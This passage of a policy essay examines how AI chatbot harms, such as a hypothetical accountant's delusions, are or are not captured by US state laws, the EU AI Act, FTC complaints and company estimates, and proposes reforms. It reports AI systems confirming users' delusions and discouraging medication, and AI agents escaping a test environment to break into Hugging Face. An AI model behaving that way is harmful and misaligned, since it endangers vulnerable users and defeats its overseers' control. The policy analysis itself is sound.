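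The accountant's case doesn't meet this definition. Delusions are not a bodily injury in the ordinary sense, and even if he had hurt himself, the case wouldn't qualify because the company had not lost control of the chatbot. A thousand similar hospitalizations wouldn't qualify either, because the law requires the injuries to come from a single incident.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency-services office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The public can also report to the office, but only the same kinds of incident. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

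New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. They shorten the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Companies covered by SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will report to the state's emergency-management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The attorney general also enforces consumer-protection law, so his office might be more interested in chatbot users than an emergency agency would be, but it still would not receive a report about the accountant.

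Even the hacking incidents that alarmed the White House have mostly fallen outside these laws. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organization GovAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met it. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from company disclosures, hacking victims, government testers and independent researchers.

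### Laws on companion chatbots

Another California law, SB 243, is closer to the accountant's case. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That may well include a general assistant that remembers its users. The law excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service.

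From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include personal information, and the office will post the data online. The referral count would include the accountant if he had written about suicide and received a hotline number, but his belief that he had discovered a law of nature would not affect it.

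The count will also be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 conversations a year in which a user is suicidal. One company detects 90 percent of them and the other 30 percent. The first will report 9,000 referrals and the second 3,000, so the safer product will appear to have three times as many users in crisis. A rise from one year to the next could mean either more suicidal users or better detection.

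SB 243 lets injured users sue for violations. A lawsuit could put the accountant's conversations on the public record, but he would have to identify a duty the company broke. Most of the law's specific duties concern suicide, self-harm, minors and telling users they are talking to a machine.

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have the attorney general create a way for companies and members of the public to report safety incidents involving chatbots. The accountant's sister could try to report his case, but it might not qualify because the bill emphasizes children. The bill went to a Senate committee on AI and social media in February 2026 and had not become law.

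### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. Its definition includes "serious harm to a person's health", even if only one person is harmed and the AI caused the harm indirectly. The accountant's ten days in a psychiatric ward could qualify if the same case occurred in the EU.

Article 73 of the Act, however, requires incident reports only for systems that the law classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and a general-purpose chatbot normally isn't one. The requirement also can't have much practical effect yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once the rules apply, a company will generally have to report a serious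 incident to national regulators within 15 days of learning of it, provided it has found a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one.

Article 55, which is more relevant to chatbots, already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act covers harm to mental as well as physical health. So a company that learned of the accountant's hospitalization, and had reason to think its model contributed, might have to report it. But the company would usually find out only from him or his family, and the public would probably never see the report.

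OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They note that the breach may not have met the European definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property. European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. The accountant's case arguably fits the text of the definition better than the breach that led to an investigation.

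### Complaints and press reports

The accountant's sister could complain to the FTC online the day he went into the hospital. The FTC accepts complaints about any business, and she wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot caused his illness. Her complaint would go into Consumer Sentinel, an FTC database that law-enforcement agencies across the country can search. The public would normally see it only if someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The FTC does not investigate individual complaints or check most of them.

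WIRED's *People Who Say They’re Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help* (2025) reports that the FTC received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary problems, such as being unable to cancel a subscription. Seven people described severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. One of them, a mother in Salt Lake City, said ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

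Seven complaints show that the FTC had heard of the problem, but they are almost no evidence of how common it is. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a great truth has no reason to complain about it. After recovering, they may be too ashamed to tell a government agency what happened, or may not think of the FTC, which people mostly associate with scams. Consumer Sentinel received about 6.5 million reports in 2024, so staff can easily overlook a few complaints about delusions unless they search for them.

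The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Its editors rely mainly on news stories and other published accounts, and group reports of the same event together. The accountant would appear there only if his family spoke to a reporter or filed a lawsuit that someone wrote about. An adult who recovers after ten days in a hospital is much less newsworthy than a teenager who dies.

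Because the database depends on news, officials also have some influence over what it contains. If a president warns about chatbots and children, reporters may look for more such cases, and the database's editors will then have more to add. The database is still useful for finding out that a type of harm has occurred and reading what people have alleged. But it can't be used to measure how often the harm occurs, and differences between its counts for two harms may reflect press coverage more than how common each harm is.

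### What companies count

AI companies can look for warning signs in the conversations themselves. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

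To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote guides to the signs of a crisis with help from mental-health experts and used them to classify conversations. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the results considerably. For example, suppose 0.05 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania and the classifier catches 80 percent of them, or 0.04 percent of all users. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else, the total is 0.07 percent, and more than two-fifths of the flags are mistakes.

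The estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because many of its 800 million users will have psychosis or mania for other reasons. Adding up the weekly figures wouldn't give a yearly total, because the accountant could be counted several weeks in a row. OpenAI would not learn from the count that he went into the hospital. To the company, he would more likely look like a user who had stopped logging in.

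Still, seven complaints about delusions in more than two years is very few compared with the roughly 560,000 users who showed possible signs in one week. If a chatbot had contributed to the symptoms of only one in 1,000 of those users, that would be 560 people, or 80 times the number of complaints WIRED found.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and in academia, used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, with a method that limits how much of users' conversations researchers see. The models rated about one conversation in 1,300 (0.08 percent) as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. This rate is close to OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but the two measure different things. OpenAI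 counted users who showed signs of illness, while the Claude study counted conversations in which the chatbot's answers might distort someone's beliefs.

The Claude study also found that users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more favorably than others. This is a serious problem for any system that relies on user complaints. The accountant, for example, would probably have rated his chatbot favorably until the week he went into the hospital.

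Companies decide whether to publish such figures, what to look for and how to define it. Outside researchers generally can't check the results, because they would need access to private conversations. If OpenAI published a lower figure next year, the reason could be a safer model, a stricter definition or a different mix of users.

### Systems compared by harm

| System | AI model hacks an outside system | User plans suicide | Adult develops delusions | Who can see the record |
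|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, once the system exists | Unclear | Unclear | Federal officials |
| SB 53, and from 2027 RAISE and SB 315 | Only if it meets the high threshold | No, in ordinary cases | No, in ordinary cases | State officials, with limited public summaries |
| SB 243 | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 | No | Public, as totals |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Only high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Only high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Only high-risk systems, from December 2027 | National regulators |
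| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed | Possibly, if serious harm results | Possibly, if serious harm results | EU AI Office |
| FTC complaints | If someone complains | If someone complains | If someone complains | Law enforcement, and the public on request |
| AI Incident Database | If someone publishes an account | If someone publishes an account | If someone publishes an account | Public |
| Company estimates | Companies disclose these separately | Share of users with warning signs | Share of users or conversations with warning signs | Company staff, and the public if the company publishes |

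No compulsory system in the United States would clearly record the accountant's delusions. He is most likely to be included in a complaint database, if his sister files a complaint, or in a company estimate that doesn't identify him as a case.

### Official framing or simpler causes?

The Force's plans match the White House's emphasis on security. Twenty visa applications that nobody processed led within a day to a demand for immediate reporting, while complaints about delusions had been sitting in the FTC's database for more than a year. But the visa incident was also much easier to act on, because Anthropic admitted it, the State Department could confirm it, and nobody had to ask whether the applications would have arrived without the AI model.

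White House framing explains very little about the state laws. California's approach goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 bill about catastrophic harm that Governor Newsom vetoed before Trump returned to office. Newsom then convened experts to recommend another approach, and SB 53 was meant to put their recommendations into practice. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower" than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch". The people who wrote SB 53 had been thinking about weapons, cyberattacks and runaway models since well before Sacks dismissed AI psychosis. New York and Illinois then adopted much the same definition. If Trump's message had determined what the states recorded, we would also expect their laws to cover the hacking incidents, but they mostly don't.

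California's SB 243 focuses on suicide because, by the time legislators passed it in September 2025, parents had gone to court over the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots. A suicide is also easier to record than a delusion, since it has a date and a death certificate, while a delusion develops gradually and relatives may disagree about when it began.

The difficulty of proving that a chatbot caused harm could discourage the FTC from bringing a case, and it affects records too. The accountant may have talked to the chatbot all night because he was already becoming manic, which would make the long conversations a symptom. But doubt about the cause is a weaker reason not to record a case than not to sue. NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to report a serious crash if automation was on shortly beforehand, whether or not it was at fault.

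Medical privacy is also an obstacle, because a hospital generally can't give a patient's diagnosis to an AI company without permission. But federal privacy rules let hospitals share information with public-health agencies that have legal authority to collect it. The Drug Abuse Warning Network gathered data from emergency-room records for decades, so privacy alone doesn't explain why no agency collects cases like the accountant's.

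The gaps in state and European law therefore have mostly ordinary causes, chiefly that legislators were writing laws about catastrophes. Official framing has more influence on whether anyone fills the gaps than it had on creating them. The Force has a deadline, a senior official designing its system and the attention of every major AI company, and it could add harm to users to the incidents it wants reported. So far, its leaders have publicly asked mainly for reports about security.

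## How could oversight of chatbots depend less on official framing?

There is a good case for letting an elected president decide whether an agency should spend its time on hacking or on users' delusions. Elena Kagan, who had worked in the Clinton White House and is now a Supreme Court justice, made the best-known version of this case in *Presidential Administration* (Kagan, 2001). She argued that if presidents don't steer agencies, appointed officials, career staff, interest groups and congressional subcommittees will, and none of them answers to a national electorate. Experts can estimate how many people a danger affects, but they have no special authority to decide which danger matters most.

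Kagan's argument supports open orders much better than it supports hints. She preferred Clinton's public directives to the Reagan administration's confidential reviews because the public could see whom to credit or blame. If FTC staff had set aside complaints about delusions after hearing David Sacks's podcast, nobody would have taken responsibility for that choice, and voters would not have known about it.

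She also argued that presidents should not override purely scientific findings, interfere when an agency decides a particular case, or direct prosecutions, though they may set broad enforcement strategy. Her argument did not extend to independent agencies, and she joined the dissent when the Supreme Court allowed presidents to fire FTC commissioners at will.

Others would give presidents less power. Strauss, in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?*, argued that when Congress assigns a decision to a particular official, the president should oversee that official's work but not make the decision. Legal Planet's *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (2017) objected that Kagan had in mind a White House that deferred to scientists, which President Trump's did not. Kagan's partial answer was that agencies free of the president often follow a congressional committee or protect their own jurisdiction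 rather than follow the science.

The case for protecting fact-gathering is stronger, because voters can reverse a president's choice of investigations at the next election only if they can find out what the investigators ignored. On August 1, 2025, Trump ordered the firing of Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, after a jobs report that also revised earlier figures. She was in the middle of a four-year term, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025).

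It would be sensible to let presidents decide what agencies investigate but make it harder for them to decide what agencies record. Choosing what to record is also a value judgment, and experts protected from presidential control can get it wrong for a long time. The FTC was an independent agency throughout the four decades it supported a misleading test for cigarette tar. Researchers exposed that mistake by studying smokers, which is a reason to let outsiders check official data, not to give presidents control of it.

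### Fixed categories and free text

Congress could write the categories of reportable harm into law, so that a president who lost interest in one couldn't drop it. It did something similar when it required yearly reports in the 1965 cigarette law. But flawed categories also stay in place until legislators amend them, as with California's SB 53, which excludes ordinary chatbot users. A law also can't guarantee that anyone will do the work it requires, as the staff cuts at the CDC's smoking office showed.

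The choice of categories matters as much as who makes it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scheme based on technical methods and designed before the type of model behind today's chatbots existed would now put most incidents under "other". Constantly revising the scheme would make its figures hard to compare from year to year. A law that listed outcomes, such as death or hospital admission, would probably stay useful longer. It would cover the hospitalized accountant, but not someone who had the same delusions at home.

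Free-text reports would help identify harms that nobody listed, because people describe what happened in their own words and analysts classify the reports later. The seven delusion complaints in the FTC's records were found this way, and the Drug Abuse Warning Network got its detail from patients' written records.

Classifying reports later also has risks, including relabeling like that of the terrorism cases. To make such changes visible, a database should keep the original label and the date of every change. Privacy is harder to protect. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, recommends leaving narrative out of standardized reports and using categories broad enough that each contains many reports. This would protect the accountant, whose colleagues could recognize him from one sentence about his theory of physics. But if the only available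 category were "mental health", analysts might never notice that chatbots were endorsing delusions. Keeping the full text but letting only a small group of analysts read it seems a better compromise.

### Figures on use

If companies had to report how much people use their chatbots, agencies could turn incident counts into rates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes estimating exposure and harm separately, because otherwise a system can look dangerous just because many people use it.

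It is not obvious whether to compare chatbots by harm per user or per hour of conversation. Suppose a general assistant has 100 million users and 100 known hospital admissions, while a companion chatbot has 2 million users and 20 admissions. The companion's rate per user is ten times as high. But if people use the assistant for six minutes a day and the companion for an hour, the two have the same hourly rate. A regulator would want both figures, since the companion may be risky mainly because people spend so long with it.

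Companies would object that reporting usage figures takes work and gives competitors information about their business. NHTSA accepted the objection about work when it declined to require mileage with its crash reports. Chatbot companies already count their users and how long each one spends on the service, so the extra work should be small for large firms. Usage figures still wouldn't correct for unreported harms.

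### What a random sample would show

In the earlier example, harms A and B each cause 1,000 incidents a year, but the agency records 300 cases of A and only 60 of B. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and each incident involves a different user, so each harm affects 1 user in 1,000. Researchers could pick users at random and find out what happened to them, whether or not anyone had complained.

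The chance that a sample of n users contains no case of B is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. To get that chance down to 5 percent, the researchers need:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

A sample of 2,995 users has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of B, and the same chance of including at least one case of A. It would contain only about three cases of each, enough to show that B exists but not to compare the two. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 cases of each, usually between 80 and 120. The researchers would then see that A and B are about equally common, even though the official record has five times as many cases of A.

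This calculation assumes that the researchers identify every case correctly. If a questionnaire wrongly flagged 1 in 200 unaffected users, a sample of 100,000 would produce about 500 false cases of B alongside the 100 real ones. Clinicians would therefore have to interview the people it flagged. Many people also won't answer, especially those who have come to distrust everyone, and a larger sample doesn't solve that problem. The researchers would also need to include people who had stopped using the chatbot, or they would miss anyone who was in the hospital.

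The National Youth Tobacco Survey is a good precedent because it can detect trends that no official has warned about, but its troubles in 2025 show how vulnerable a federal survey is. A university or a state could run its own survey of chatbot users, though it would need chatbot companies' help to draw a random sample.

Auditors could avoid unanswered questionnaires by reading the conversations of randomly chosen users. But to find the roughly 200 people in the sample who had suffered A or B, they would have to search the private conversations of about 99,800 people who had suffered neither. Many of those conversations would be about illness, sex or family quarrels. Removing names would only partly protect users' privacy because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, researchers have found ways to identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

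AI models could do most of the reading inside the company, as they did in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, while an outside auditor chose the sample and checked the definitions. The company could then publish only totals, with a little random noise added to protect individuals. However, *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that such noise can hide rare categories, which are often the ones an early-warning system needs to find. A less intrusive method would be to survey users first, then ask those who report a serious problem for permission to read their conversations. This would avoid searching 99,800 strangers' chats, although people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

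### Who should keep the records?

Companies have a reason to hold back when they report problems to an agency that can fine them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how aviation deals with this. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so pilots can report mistakes to an agency that doesn't license them.

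Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They found that the same system rarely works both for learning from accidents and for punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. They suggest that the two goals may need separate systems. For chatbots, this could mean a confidential channel for employees and a public one that leads to investigations. The drawback is that the FTC might not learn about a serious violation that an engineer had reported in confidence.

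Separating the records from the FTC would do less to protect them from the president. NASA also answers to the president. A fact-gathering body whose members he could not fire would still need money and staff, and the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) describes significant staff losses across the federal statistical system.

Collecting reports from several kinds of people may better protect oversight from the influence of official framing. An estimated 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If doctors, relatives and employees could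 all report harm from chatbots, they could keep doing so even if a White House message made companies less forthcoming.

Publishing the reports lets outsiders look for patterns that an agency has missed or ignored, as they did with the youth tobacco data and the DEA's pill records. But people can easily mistake unchecked reports for a measure of how common a problem is, as happened with the 16,000 complaints about social media bias. An agency could publish coded reports every month, alongside figures on chatbot use, and let approved researchers read the full text under confidentiality rules.

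Congress could also let state attorneys general enforce a federal reporting law, as they already do with the federal law on children's online privacy. They have pursued harms from social media and chatbots without waiting for federal action, so giving them this power would make it less likely that a harm is ignored entirely. It would also create conflicting demands on companies and more room for partisan investigations like those of Media Matters in Missouri and Texas.

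### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Published proposals differ mainly over whether an incident means harm to people or a loss of control over an AI system. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) took the broader approach. They proposed mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports that share standard fields, including the type of event, the severity of the harm and who was affected. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. It counts harm to a single person's health as an incident, even if the AI caused it indirectly.

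A proposed AI Incident Reporting Act in Congress would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), the bill covers models that evade controls, gain unauthorized access or resist shutdown, and sets fines of up to $2 million. GovAI, which also focuses on the most advanced models, recommends reporting near-misses, investigating serious cases independently and giving some legal protection to companies that report early.

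*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending the European Union's reporting duty to every type of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a public form with a question about whether a flaw has already harmed anyone, and the report is routed accordingly.

| Proposal | What it covers | Includes events that harmed no one? | Would it cover the accountant? |
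|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Harm to people, rights, property, infrastructure or the environment | Yes | Probably |
| OECD | Much the same harms | No | Probably |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Loss of control, unauthorized access and dangerous abilities | Yes | Probably not |
| GovAI | Incidents involving the most advanced models, including during training | Yes | Unlikely |
| *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* | All types of incident | Not specified | Yes |
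| *FLARE-AI* | Flaws and harms that anyone reports | Yes | Yes, if his sister reports it |

Even the broad definitions don't settle how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If an update makes a chatbot more flattering and 500 users develop delusions, a database could record either 1 case or 500. Recording each affected person as a separate case, with a code identifying the update, would preserve both numbers.

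### When alarm inflates a harm

A system built to catch neglected harms can also exaggerate well-publicized ones, just as publicity increased the number of complaints about Toyotas. If chatbot delusions caused national alarm, families might reasonably blame a chatbot for a relative's past illness, whether or not it played a part. Analysts can detect some of this exaggeration by comparing the date of each incident with the date of the report, as NHTSA did. Surveying a random sample also helps, though news coverage can affect people's answers too.

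Badly chosen reporting categories could make chatbots less useful to people in distress. If companies had to report every conversation with signs of suicidal planning as an incident, the easiest way to improve their record would be to make the chatbot end any conversation about suicide. The official count would fall, but some people would lose the only conversation they were willing to have. The FDA's advisers had similar concerns about restricting opioids. Requiring chatbot companies to report deaths and hospital admissions, rather than every mention of distress, would reduce this risk.

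Reporting requirements would also be harder on small developers. NHTSA's estimate for crash reporting works out to about 181 hours a year per company. That is little for a carmaker, but it is more than a month of one employee's time at a three-person chatbot company. A small company would usually have fewer incidents to report, though it would still need someone who understood the rules.

Exempting small companies altogether would leave some dangers unreported. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that independent reporting should cover more than the largest developers, because freely available models can also do serious damage. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A reasonable compromise would excuse small companies from reporting routine usage figures but still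 require them to report any death or hospital admission they learn about.

### Cases that need no new data

Regulators can already use consumer-protection law against some of these harms without knowing how many people they affect. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot directs users in crisis to professional help, but its own tests show that the chatbot fails to in three of every ten such conversations. The FTC could demand the test results and bring a deception case.

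Cases about what a company left out are harder. The FTC's 1964 argument for cigarette warnings rested on the surgeon general's report, and nobody has made a comparable finding about chatbots and delusions. Deception law also lets a company protect itself by promising less about safety without making its product any safer.

The ban on unfair practices applies even if a company promises nothing. But the FTC wrote in its 1980 policy statement that emotional harm alone would not ordinarily count as a substantial injury. A hospital bill and lost wages are easier to prove. In the Claude study, users rated potentially harmful conversations favorably, which suggests that many don't recognize the danger at the time. This could help the FTC show that users could not reasonably have avoided the injury.

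Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care for chatbot companies in place of voluntary commitments. A clear duty would make cases against these companies easier, but it would require new legislation. Under existing law, the FTC's leaders can decline to bring a case, but attorneys general in most states can enforce similar state laws without the FTC's agreement.

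The best evidence of unfair design may be in a company's own product tests. If a company tried a version of its chatbot that challenged delusions more often, found that it worked, and rejected it because people spent less time talking to it, those tests would be good evidence that the company could have prevented the injury. The company would have to explain what benefit to users justified keeping the more harmful version.
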